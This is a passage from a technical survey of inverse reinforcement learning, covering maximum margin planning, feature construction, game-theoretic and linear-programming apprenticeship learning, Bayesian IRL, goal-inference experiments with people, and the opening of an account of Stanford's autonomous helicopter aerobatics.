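Without the last term, the teacher's path would have to cost less than every alternative by at least the alternative's loss. For example, a path that differs from the teacher's in forty cells would have to cost at least 40 more. The slack ζ_i lets an example violate this rule, but the objective penalizes the violation. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results with a smoothed loss, which treats a path right next to the teacher's as nearly correct.

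As in Ng and Russell's program, something has to limit the size of the weights, so the learner also pays for large ones. In its simplest form, the objective is to minimize

(1/N) Σᵢ [w·F_iμ_i − min over μ of (w·F_i − l_i)·μ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The expression in square brackets is the slack that example i needs. Its minimum runs over an enormous number of paths, but an ordinary planner can find it. The learner subtracts the loss from the cost map, which makes cells away from the teacher's path artificially cheap, and runs the planner on the result. If the planner returns the path μ*_i, the learner updates the weights with a step of size α:

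w ← w − α[(1/N) Σᵢ F_i(μ_i − μ*_i) + λw]

This is a step of the subgradient method, which extends gradient descent to functions with sharp corners. It raises the cost of features that are more common on the planner's path than on the teacher's and lowers the cost of those that are less common.

Suppose the teacher's path crosses ten cells of road, and a direct path crosses six cells of grass. Every cell starts with a cost of 1, so the road costs 10 and the grass costs 6, or 0 after the learner subtracts the loss. The planner takes the grass. With α = 0.04 and λ small enough to ignore, the cost of a road cell falls to 1 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.6, and the cost of a grass cell rises to 1 + 0.04 × 6 = 1.24. The road now costs 6 and the grass 7.44, but the planner still takes the grass during training because subtracting the loss lowers its cost to 1.44. A second update lowers the cost of a road cell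 to 0.2 and raises the cost of a grass cell to 1.48. The road then costs 2 and the grass 2.88 even after the subtraction, so the learner stops.

The whole problem can also be written as one quadratic program, but that program needs a constraint for every state and action on every map. The subgradient method needs only a planner, so it can use A*, a standard fast search for the cheapest path. Ratliff and colleagues also analyzed a version that processes one map at a time. If some weights w* satisfy every constraint without slack, and no cell's feature vector is longer than 1, a suitable λ keeps the total loss over n maps below ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). The average loss per map therefore shrinks toward zero as n grows, and the bound does not depend on the size of the maps.

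### Tests on overhead maps

The first test used a color satellite image. The features were five color classes, plus blurred versions of them to indicate what was nearby. Ratliff and colleagues gave the learner a single example path in one region and ran the planner in another. When the example followed a road, the planner followed roads, and when the example went through trees, the planner stayed under cover. The features and the algorithm were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the demonstration, though the evidence consists of pictures rather than measured errors.

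The second test used laser readings from a helicopter flight over the area. In a region the researchers had kept out of training, the planner's paths often matched the teacher's. Where they differed, the planner's paths still used roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Ratliff and colleagues compared these results with two other ways of learning from a teacher. A classifier predicted the next move correctly 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths matched the teacher's poorly. Even at 85% accuracy, if its errors were independent, it would get ten moves in a row right only about one time in five.

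In the other comparison, a person labeled areas of the map as low, medium or high cost, and a program learned costs from the labels. The labeler knew how the planner worked and had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning. The new cost maps looked right, but the planner performed significantly worse with them. Costs that look plausible cell by cell can still lead the planner to choose the wrong path, and this is a good reason to include the planner in the training.

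### When no reward clearly explains the behavior

Slack can allow for occasional mistakes, but Ziebart, Maas and colleagues argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that it does not solve the problem. They say maximum margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behavior both optimal and much better than every alternative. They think this is common because people act imperfectly and the planner's model may leave out some of what they are responding to. Their own method predicted taxi routes better than maximum margin planning did.

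Suppose two roads, A and B, connect the same two places. Each crosses ten cells, and they share none. A driver takes A one day and B the next. Let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The first day's example requires A's reward to be higher by 10, so its slack is 10 − d, and the second day's slack is 10 + d. The total is 20 for any d from −10 to 10, so within that range only the penalty on large weights affects the choice. That penalty is smallest when every weight is zero, so the learner returns the degenerate reward.

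If the driver takes A on seven days out of ten, the total slack is

7(10 + d) + 3(10 − d) = 100 + 4d,

which is smallest at d = −10. When λ is small, the learner makes A cheaper by 10, exactly as it would for a driver who always takes A. The planner then chooses A every time, and the costs contain no trace of the three trips on B.

Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell make the opposite complaint about feature matching in their longer 2009 account, *Learning to Search*. They say that on real problems almost no optimal policy matches the demonstration's feature totals, because experts are rarely optimal and are not really acting in the designer's model. The learner then needs a mixture of policies, and infinitely many mixtures match the totals. Maximum margin planning at least returns one definite path. They credit Ziebart and colleagues with resolving these difficulties for feature matching.

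### A game against the reward

Maximum margin planning still trains the learner to imitate the expert. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire questioned that goal, because a learner that matches a bad expert also performs badly.

Their method requires the designer to know the sign of every weight. For example, a designer who is sure that collisions are bad can define a feature for avoiding them, so that a higher total is always better. All the weights are then at least zero, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1. They treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a mixed policy ψ and an adversary picks the weights that make the learner look worst in comparison with the expert. The learner's best guaranteed advantage is

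v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

Since the weights form an average, the adversary can do no better than to put all the weight on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the expert. The learner can always get an advantage of zero by copying the expert, so v* is never negative. If v* is positive, the learner beats the expert under every allowed set of weights.

Suppose that three ways of driving have these discounted totals:

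| Way of driving | Speed | Avoiding collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4 | 4 |
| Fast and reckless | 10 | 2 |
| Slow and careful | 2 | 10 |

Fast driving is worse than the expert's if only collisions matter, and slow driving is worse if only speed matters. But a learner that picks fast or slow with equal probability before each drive averages a total of 6 on each feature. Under any allowed weights, the learner earns 6 on average and the expert earns 4, so v* = 2 and the learner doesn't need to know how much speed matters compared with safety.

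The learner does need to know that neither feature is bad. If speed might be undesirable, the designer has to include its negative as another feature. The expert's total on that feature is −4 and the mixture's is −6, so the mixture's advantage disappears. Syed and Schapire show that including the negative of every feature forces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert. The guarantee also applies only to the average over drives, and half of the learner's drives in this example are reckless.

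Syed and Schapire found the mixture by adapting Freund and Schapire's algorithm for large games. It starts with equal weights and finds the best policy under them. It then lowers the weight of features on which that policy beats the expert and raises the weight of those on which it falls short. If the first policy is fast and reckless, for example, avoiding collisions gets more weight, and the next policy is slow and careful. After T rounds, the learner mixes all T policies with equal probability. With k features, the number of rounds needed grows with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's analysis.

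Syed and Schapire tested the method in a driving simulator with one feature each for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
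| Game method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduced both experts, including their collisions. The game method halved the fast expert's collision rate without slowing down. With the bad expert, it drove at medium speed and had no accidents, but the table shows the same results when it had no expert. Its good driving there therefore came from the designer's knowledge of the sign of each feature's weight rather than from the demonstrations. If the designer had one of those signs wrong, the method could do worse than the expert.

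Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for unknown dynamics. It estimates the results of moves the expert makes often and treats every other move as leading to a "dead state", which discourages the learner from trying unfamiliar moves.

### One linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the rounds of the game with a single calculation. Their unknowns are the numbers x(s,a), each of which is the expected discounted number of times the learner will be in state s and take action a. These numbers have to be consistent with the dynamics. If α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability of moving there from s′ after taking a′, then

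Σₐ x(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′,a′)P(s | s′,a′), and x(s,a) ≥ 0,

where the second sum is over every state s′ and action a′. In other words, visits to a state come either from starting there or from arriving from somewhere else. Each feature's total under the learner's policy is now a weighted sum of the unknowns, Σ φᵢ(s,a)x(s,a). The program maximizes a number B, subject to these constraints and

B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s,a)x(s,a) − μ_E,i for every feature i.

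The largest possible B is v*. Dividing x(s,a) by the total for state s gives the probability of taking action a there. The result is one stationary policy, which depends only on the current state. The same step can convert Abbeel and Ng's mixtures into single policies.

Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 95% of an optimal expert's value on grids like Abbeel and Ng's. On a grid with 48 by 48 cells and a separate feature for every cell, the linear program took 11 seconds. The two standard versions of the game method took 1,402 and 2,321 seconds, so the program was up to about 200 times faster. The advantage depends on the problem, though. On the largest grid, with 256 by 256 cells but only 64 features, the program took 589 seconds and the faster standard version took 1,470.

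These timings came from optimal experts. For a second test, the researchers designed three driving experts, each of which was optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. They scored every policy by its average value over 10,000 randomly chosen sets of weights:

| Expert's strength | Expert | Linear program | Game method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
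| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both methods beat every expert, but the game method did better each time. Syed and colleagues suggest that the linear program is poor at choosing among several policies that all improve on the expert. With the fast expert, for example, ties arise because it already has the highest possible speed total. No policy can beat it on every feature, so B cannot exceed zero, and the program gives the same score to a policy that only equals the expert and one that is equally fast and also avoids collisions. Both methods have the same theoretical guarantee, so the guarantee does not reflect this difference.

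### Building new features

All of these methods fail if no weighted sum of the features can express what the expert wants. Later in 2006, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, extended maximum margin planning to construct additional features. Their method, MMPBoost, repeats the following steps:

1. Learn costs from the current features, subtract the loss, and plan a path.
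2. Label the cells on the planned path +1 and those on the teacher's path −1.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their original features.
4. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map, and add its output as a new feature.

For example, if the planner cuts across a field while the teacher keeps to a track, the new feature will tend to distinguish field from track. The classifier is usually a small decision tree, so the feature can use combinations of measurements, unlike a weighted sum.

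To test this, Ratliff and colleagues drew paths on a grayscale overhead image. The only features were the image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. The original linear method couldn't build a useful cost map from these and planned almost straight lines. MMPBoost followed human paths well in a region outside its training area, and the first feature it constructed was largely a road detector. MMPBoost also did better than the linear method with features hand-designed for this kind of image.

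A harder test used recordings from a large robot that an experienced operator had driven by remote control over several kilometers of rough terrain. The learner had only the robot's lasers and cameras, while the operator walked behind or beside the robot and could see more. The recordings also didn't show where the operator intended to go at each moment, so the researchers assumed that the next 10 meters driven were the intended path. This gave them 301 short examples. After a few rounds, MMPBoost had a clearly lower average loss on these examples than the robot's existing cost system, which engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. In one case the old system planned a shortcut through dense woods, while the learned costs kept the robot on a narrow path, as the operator had done. However, the learner started from the engineers' feature maps, and the paper reports no separate test set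 for this comparison.

### Legged robots and Crusher

Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues also used a slow computer program as the expert. A legged robot can plan each footstep, but the search is often too slow for a changing environment. The researchers ran a footstep planner on random terrain and recorded how the robot's body moved. MMPBoost then learned to turn a height map of the terrain into a two-dimensional cost map whose lowest-cost paths resembled those movements. Planning a path on this map took little computation, and the footstep planner could use the path to decide which steps to consider first.

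They tried this on two robots, the two-legged HRP-2 and the four-legged LittleDog. In the setting people commonly use, the footstep planner searched on average about 11 times fewer possibilities for HRP-2 than with a hand-designed guide, and 3.5 times fewer for LittleDog. The ratio for HRP-2 varied widely between terrains, with a standard deviation of 32, so a few very large gains probably account for much of that average. The HRP-2 plans also scored slightly worse on the planner's own measure. They ran the LittleDog plans on the actual robot.

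*Learning to Search* describes a simpler successor called LEARCH. A* needs every cost to be positive, which MMPBoost ensured with an extra optimization inside each round. LEARCH instead learns the logarithm of the cost, s(f), and gives the planner

c(f) = exp(s(f)),

which is positive for any s. In each round, the learner fits a function to the same +1 and −1 labels and adds a multiple of it to s. Adding 0.5 to s multiplies the cost by about 1.65, whether the cost was 1 or 100. Ratliff and colleagues argue that this suits terrain, where costs can differ enormously between a road and a cliff.

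Carnegie Mellon researchers applied LEARCH to Crusher, a large off-road vehicle sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008), in *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, used overhead data to learn the cost map that the vehicle is given before it sets out. *Learning to Search* shows the kind of training data involved, paths that an expert drew by hand on satellite images. The conference proceedings report more than 150 kilometers of autonomous driving, while Silver and colleagues' abstract on the university's website gives more than 300. Both distances show that the learned costs were usable on a real vehicle, but not how often it chose a bad path.

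The overhead map cannot include obstacles that appear later or are too small to see from above. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz's *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning* (2009) extended the approach to the vehicle's own sensors, which give an incomplete picture of the terrain that changes as the vehicle drives. The researchers also adapted the approach to noisy and imperfect demonstrations, and tested it over hundreds of kilometers.

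### Too many features

MMPBoost helps when the features are too simple, but it cannot ignore irrelevant ones. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduces a method called FIRL, which starts from a large collection of component features and builds logical combinations of those relevant to the expert's behavior.

One of their test drivers, the "outlaw", shows why combinations are necessary. This driver speeds except near police cars. Suppose the reward is

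R = a × fast + b × police nearby,

where each feature is either 0 or 1. Driving fast adds a to the reward whether or not the police are nearby, so no choice of a and b makes speeding good in one case and bad in the other. A third feature, which is 1 only when the car is fast and the police are nearby, solves the problem if its weight is below −a.

Levine and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. Besides the outlaw, they used a "lawful" driver who didn't speed in the right-hand lane. The results for the lawful driver were as follows:

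| Method | Wrong actions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, started with a speed feature | 24.1% | 2.410 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 1.068 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 1.053 |

MMPBoost did no better than the linear method, and both soon slowed to the lowest speed. To help MMPBoost, the researchers then started it with only one relevant feature, for speed, and let it add the others as needed. This version matched the expert's average speed exactly, but in videos it sped in the right lane, which the lawful driver avoided. Levine and colleagues explain that MMPBoost builds its features by comparing just two paths, while FIRL uses every state.

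FIRL still chose the wrong action in more than a fifth of cases, and its inventors designed the test and ran the competing methods themselves. It can also combine only the components that the designer supplies. Levine and colleagues point out that the learned reward and its features can be transferred to a new environment that has the same components. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) presents a probabilistic method that learns a nonlinear reward from imperfect demonstrations and estimates how relevant each feature is.

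## Can a learner assign probabilities to rewards?

A learner can assign probabilities to rewards if it has a prior and a model of the expert. The prior gives the probability of each possible reward before the learner has observed any behavior, and the model gives the probability that the expert takes each action under each reward. Bayes' rule combines the two with the recordings of the expert's behavior to give a new set of probabilities, the posterior. The learner then does not have to pick one reward from the many that fit the recordings.

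### Choices as constraints

The idea of assigning probabilities to rewards has roots in decision analysis, where an adviser must find out how much a client values each possible outcome. In *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000), Chajewska and Koller objected that traditional decision theory needs the client's entire utility function, a number for every outcome, and makes no use of experience with other clients. They treated the utilities as uncertain quantities and learned a probability distribution over them, partly from a database of real people's utilities in prenatal diagnosis. The distribution was a mixture of bell curves, each representing a group of people with similar preferences. An adviser could use it to estimate a new client's utilities from far fewer questions.

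A year later, *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, 2001) replaced the questions with observed choices. A rational agent's choice has at least as high an expected utility as the alternatives. Expected utility is a weighted sum of utilities, so each choice gives a linear constraint on the utilities, and the learner keeps only the part of the prior that satisfies it. The paper used small diagrams of choices and chance events rather than MDPs.

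In an invented example, the best outcome has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and a middling one has an unknown utility u, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent chooses the middling outcome over a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. So u is at least 0.6, and its average rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent then gives up the middling outcome for a gamble with a 90% chance of the best, which puts u between 0.6 and 0.9. But if the agent mistakenly gives it up for a gamble with a 50% chance of the best, u would also have to be at most 0.5, and no value would fit all three choices.

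### The Boltzmann action model

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), applied the Bayesian approach to MDPs and allowed for such slips. They assume that the expert is trying to maximize its total reward, is not taking actions just to explore, and follows a policy that stays the same over time. The probability of an action is then

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ\*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(αQ\*(s, b, R)),

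where the sum is over all the actions b available in state s. This is the Boltzmann action model. Q\* is the value of taking the action now and acting optimally afterward. The number α represents the learner's confidence in the expert. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the expert almost always takes the best one.

Rust's formula for bus engines has the same form, with 1/α as the temperature. However, Q\* is calculated as if the expert will make no later mistakes, although the model allows for mistakes at every step. Normalizing each action choice separately also causes a problem called label bias when a learner compares whole routes.

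Since the policy is fixed, the learner can multiply the probabilities of the separate actions. After n of them, the posterior is

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The designer chooses the prior P(R) to suit the problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a designer who knows nothing, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior, which favors rewards near zero, when most states probably don't matter. For tasks with a few goal states, they suggest a beta prior, which favors rewards at the high and low ends of the range.

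The Laplace prior connects this model to Ng and Russell's first linear program because its logarithm subtracts a constant times the absolute value of each reward, as their penalty did. Ramachandran and Amir state, without giving a proof, that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under this prior when the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy. On this reading, the algorithm's preference for simple rewards is an assumption that such rewards are more common.

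### Two rewards and three actions

In the three-state example, the expert can go to A, B or C from any state, and γ = 0.9. Without the model, a learner that saw the expert always go to B could not choose between the rewards (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.9), which differ only at C.

Suppose these are the only two candidates, each with a prior probability of one half, and α = 2. Under the first reward, going to B is worth 0.9 more than going to A or C. Under the second, it is worth 0.9 more than going to A but only 0.09 more than going to C. The formula gives these probabilities:

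| Reward for A, B, C | Go to A | Go to B | Go to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.124 | 0.752 | 0.124 |
| (0, 1, 0.9) | 0.083 | 0.500 | 0.418 |

The learner sees the expert go to B, to B again, and then to C. After the first two actions, the likelihoods are 0.752² = 0.565 and 0.500² = 0.250, so the first reward has a probability of 69%. The trip to C multiplies the likelihoods by 0.124 and 0.418, giving 0.070 and 0.104. The second reward is now more probable, at 0.104 / 0.174, or about 60%, because the learner has used the expert's slip as evidence about the expert's second choice.

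The answer depends heavily on α and also on the prior. With α = 5, a trip to C would be very unlikely under the first reward, and the same three actions give the second reward a probability of 93%. With α = 2 and a prior probability of only 20% for the second reward, its probability after the three actions would be 27%. The designer can't tell from the three actions which α or which prior is right.

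The example divides by a separate total for each state and reward, as the formula requires. Ramachandran and Amir's posterior mistakenly treats these totals as one constant, even though they depend on the reward. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the expert's behavior, but at γ = 0.9 it raises every Q\* by 10. With α = 2 and three observed actions, this makes their expression e⁶⁰ times as large, so it favors higher rewards even when they explain the behavior no better.

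### Why the average reward is enough

The rewards in a posterior may have different best policies, but Ramachandran and Amir prove that the learner can minimize its expected loss by averaging the rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and finding the best policy for that mean reward. This works because, with the transition probabilities fixed, a policy's value is linear in the reward, as in Ng and Russell's formula for V, so its expected value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward.

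In the three-state example, the mean reward is (0, 1, 0.54). A learner that maximizes it goes to B, or to C rather than A if someone locks B. The mean is the right reward for choosing an action, even though it describes the expert poorly, since the learner is certain that C is worth either 0 or 0.9.

The proof covers a learner acting in a known environment, and Ramachandran and Amir leave open what happens when the learner's transition probabilities differ from the expert's. The algebra still works if the reward depends only on the state, but the result may then depend on the prior. On the dry road of the earlier driving example, no action led to a crash, so recordings made there are equally probable whether a crash is worth 0 or −8. If the prior gives each value a probability of 50%, the mean value of a crash is −4. On ice, overtaking is then worth 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.4, so the car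 stays behind the truck, which is worth 0.5. If the prior had given −8 a probability of 40%, the mean would be −3.2 and the car would overtake.

The full posterior becomes useful when the car can ask a question. If it learned that a crash is worth 0, it would overtake and expect 1.2, and if it learned that the value is −8, it would stay and get 0.5. The average is 0.85, which is 0.35 more than it would expect without the answer. A car with a single reward of −4 would choose the same action but would calculate no benefit from asking. Chajewska and Koller had used this kind of calculation to decide which questions to ask a client, and later proposals for machines that are uncertain about human preferences used it again.

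### Sampling the posterior

With a separate reward for every state, the learner can't list all the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through them instead. It places the possible rewards on a fine grid, starts at a random point, and finds the best policy there. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a neighboring reward at random.
2. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under it, and if not, update the policy.
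3. Move there if the new reward is more probable. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new reward's probability to the old one's.

If a proposed reward is half as probable as the current one, the algorithm accepts it half the time. In the long run, the random walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, and the average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean. Neighboring rewards usually have the same best policy or a very similar one, so the algorithm rarely has to solve an MDP from scratch.

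Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states, N, if the largest reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They say this is hardly a restriction, because one can scale the rewards back up afterward. But the proof keeps α fixed, and smaller rewards with the same α describe an expert who acts more randomly. As the number of states grows, the guarantee therefore holds only if the expert's actions reveal less and less about the reward.

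### Tests on simulated experts

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states. They drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution but gave the learner a uniform prior. One simulated expert had learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both experts, the Bayesian method's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards, and its policies lost less value relative to the optimal policy.

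This is a fair test of the claim that the method tolerates imperfect experts. It is a weaker test of the value of keeping a whole distribution, because Ng and Russell's program assumes an optimal expert and favors rewards of zero, and neither assumption held here. A method that returned a single reward but allowed for the expert's mistakes would have been a closer comparison.

A second experiment tested the prior in simulated adventure games where an agent looks for treasure and avoids traps. Two states that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, often have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir built this similarity into the prior with the Ising model, a physics model of magnets in which neighboring atoms influence one another. The learner's reward estimates were significantly more accurate than with a uniform or Gaussian prior. However, Ramachandran and Amir knew how the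 games worked, and a prior based on a wrong belief about them could have made the results worse.

### Adjusting the reward to match the policy

The Boltzmann model is also useful without a prior. Neu and Szepesvári, in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2007), return one reward and judge it by how closely the resulting policy resembles the expert's. Their learner guesses the reward's weights, solves the MDP, and converts the action values into a policy with the Boltzmann formula. It then computes the loss

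J = Σ μ_E(s) (π(a | s) − π_E(a | s))²,

where the sum is over all states and actions, π_E is the expert's observed policy, and μ_E(s) is the share of time the expert spent in state s. Behavioral cloning could minimize the same loss. But here the learner adjusts a reward, so it can also work out what to do in states the expert avoided.

To reduce the loss, the learner needs the derivative of each action value with respect to each weight. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this derivative is the expected discounted total of that weight's feature after the action, so the learner can compute it like any other value. The derivative may not exist at weights where the best policy switches, but Neu and Szepesvári prove that these weights have measure zero, so a search will almost never hit one.

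The effect of a step in ordinary gradient descent depends on the units of the features. If a designer records a distance in decimeters instead of meters, the feature becomes ten times as large. The gradient for its weight also becomes ten times as large, as does the effect of any change in that weight, so a single step changes the reward a hundred times as much. Neu and Szepesvári solved this with the natural gradient, which measures the length of a step by how much the policy changes rather than how much the weights do. With small steps, the learner passes through the same policies whatever the units.

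Redundant weights cause a different problem. In the two-state example, the policy depends only on R(B) − R(A), so raising both rewards by the same amount doesn't change it. The natural gradient normally requires inverting a matrix, which is impossible when some changes to the weights leave the policy unchanged. Neu and Szepesvári use a generalized inverse instead, so the weights don't move in those directions. The search then works despite the redundancy, but the reward it finds still depends on where it starts. For the expert who goes to B nine times in ten, with α = 1, a learner that starts at (0, 0) ends near (−1.2, 1.2), and one that starts at (5, 5) ends near (3.8, 6.2).

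Neu and Szepesvári also criticize Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for depending on the scale of the features. If each collision adds only 0.01 to its feature, a learner could match the expert's total to within 0.1 and still have ten more collisions than the expert. Abbeel and Ng's limit on the weights rules out an expert who cares that much about such a small difference, but the designer has to know this when choosing the units.

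The main test used 10-by-10 grids with five random features and ten recordings of 100 steps each. The researchers also mixed the features together with a random linear transformation, and in another test added random noise to them. The average losses were as follows:

| Features | Natural gradient | Plain gradient | Max-margin method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Transformed | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
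| Noisy | 0.0163 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The plain gradient did best with the original features, but the natural gradient did much better once the features changed. RPROP, a standard method that adapts the step size for each weight, was nearly as robust as the natural gradient. The comparison with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method is less fair. Neu and Szepesvári helped that method by scoring only the best policy it found in 100 rounds. But they scored it by the loss that their own method minimizes, whereas Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's return, which a policy can do while taking different actions from the expert's.

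In a simulation of sailing across a small lake in changing wind, the natural gradient method also matched the expert in more states than the max-margin method did. Like most methods of the period, it required solving an MDP for every adjustment. Neu and Szepesvári call this a significant barrier to using the method.

### Do people infer goals this way?

Russell had wanted inverse reinforcement learning to help explain human and animal behavior. Cognitive scientists used it to explain how people understand one another. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) describes an observer who assumes that an agent plans sensibly, then works backward from the agent's actions to infer its goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested the idea in three experiments.

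Participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze. In the first experiment, the maze had three marked goals and a wall, sometimes with a gap. The animation paused along the way, and 16 people rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated how likely each goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point.

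The models assumed that each move had a cost based on its distance and that the alien chose moves according to the Boltzmann formula. They differed in their priors. One allowed only a single fixed goal, another let the goal change along the way, and a third allowed a subgoal, such as an errand on the way home. Baker and colleagues compared them with a simple rule that looked only at the latest move. The correlations with people's average ratings, cross-validated to guard against overfitting, were as follows:

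| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best model, so a correlation of 0.97 is not by itself strong evidence for inverse planning. Trials in which the latest moves fitted two goals equally well provide better evidence. In some of these, the alien had earlier gone around the wall although a gap offered a shorter way to goal B. People rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B. The planning models also gave A a higher probability, while the simple rule gave the two goals almost equal probabilities.

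The third experiment tested whether people used what they had inferred to predict new paths. When paths from different starting points all made a detour through the same place, people expected the next path to go there too, and the effect was stronger for longer detours. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of goal, so it had no basis for predicting another one in the same place.

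No single prior worked best in every experiment, and the best value of α also varied. For the changing-goal model, the best value was 2 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second. For the subgoal model in the third, it was 5. Baker and colleagues suggest reasons for this, including instructions in the second experiment that may have made the aliens seem less predictable. But they estimated α from the ratings, and a machine watching a person would need another way to estimate it.

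Baker and colleagues also gave participants information that an ordinary observer lacks. They told them in the instructions that the dot was an intelligent being, and in the first two experiments they labeled the possible goals. They did not tell participants the penalty for each move or how reliably the aliens acted. They assumed that people already have beliefs about both, and left it to future research to test whether those beliefs match the model's assumptions.

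## How did a helicopter learn aerobatics from a pilot?

Stanford University's autonomous helicopters learned their most difficult aerobatics by following flight paths that a program had estimated from several attempts by a pilot. Between 2005 and 2010, Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and their colleagues got the helicopters to perform flips, loops, landings without engine power and two complete airshows. The researchers called the work apprenticeship learning, but inverse reinforcement learning played only a small part in it.

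The helicopters were radio-controlled competition models about 1.4 meters long, weighing about 5 kilograms. In the MDP, the state is the helicopter's position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, with three numbers for each. An action sets four controls: one tilts the helicopter forward or back, one tilts it left or right, one turns the tail, and one changes the thrust of the main rotor. A computer on the ground estimated the state from onboard sensors and, during most of the aerobatics, from cameras on the ground, then sent commands by radio.

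Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method assumed that the learner already knew the transition probabilities, but nobody knows them for a helicopter. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) explains that no textbook model can accurately predict a helicopter's motion from its dimensions and specifications alone. The researchers therefore had to learn the dynamics from flights.

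### Learning the dynamics without crashing

A reinforcement learning program usually learns how its environment works by trial and error. Kearns and Singh's E³ algorithm deliberately visits situations it cannot yet predict well. Abbeel and Ng objected in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2005) that this could easily crash a helicopter. Exploration had already caused their first crash, even with a person flying. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, which strained the rotor head until it disintegrated in midair.

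Their own algorithm starts with a teacher and never explores on purpose:

1. Record the teacher performing the task.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics to all the recordings so far, and find the best policy in that model.
3. Fly that policy. If it does as well as the teacher, stop. Otherwise, add the new recordings and go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that this loop ends with a policy about as good as the teacher's. The proof relies on a result called the simulation lemma. Suppose a flight lasts H steps and no step earns more than R_max. Suppose also that, in the situations a policy usually reaches, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the true one, and that the policy strays outside those situations with a probability of at most η. The model's estimate of the policy's return is then wrong by at most

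H²εR_max + ηHR_max.

With 100 steps, a maximum reward of 1, ε = 0.0005 and η = 0.01, the error is at most 5 + 1 = 6, while the highest possible return is about 100.

The teacher's recordings make the model accurate in the situations the teacher usually reaches, so the model gives a good estimate of the teacher's return. The best policy in the model must have an estimated return at least as high. If that policy then flies much worse than the teacher on the real helicopter, the model must be wrong about some of the situations the policy reached, and the failed flight provides data about them. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate. The teacher doesn't have to be good, as long as some of the recordings reach the situations that a good policy would.

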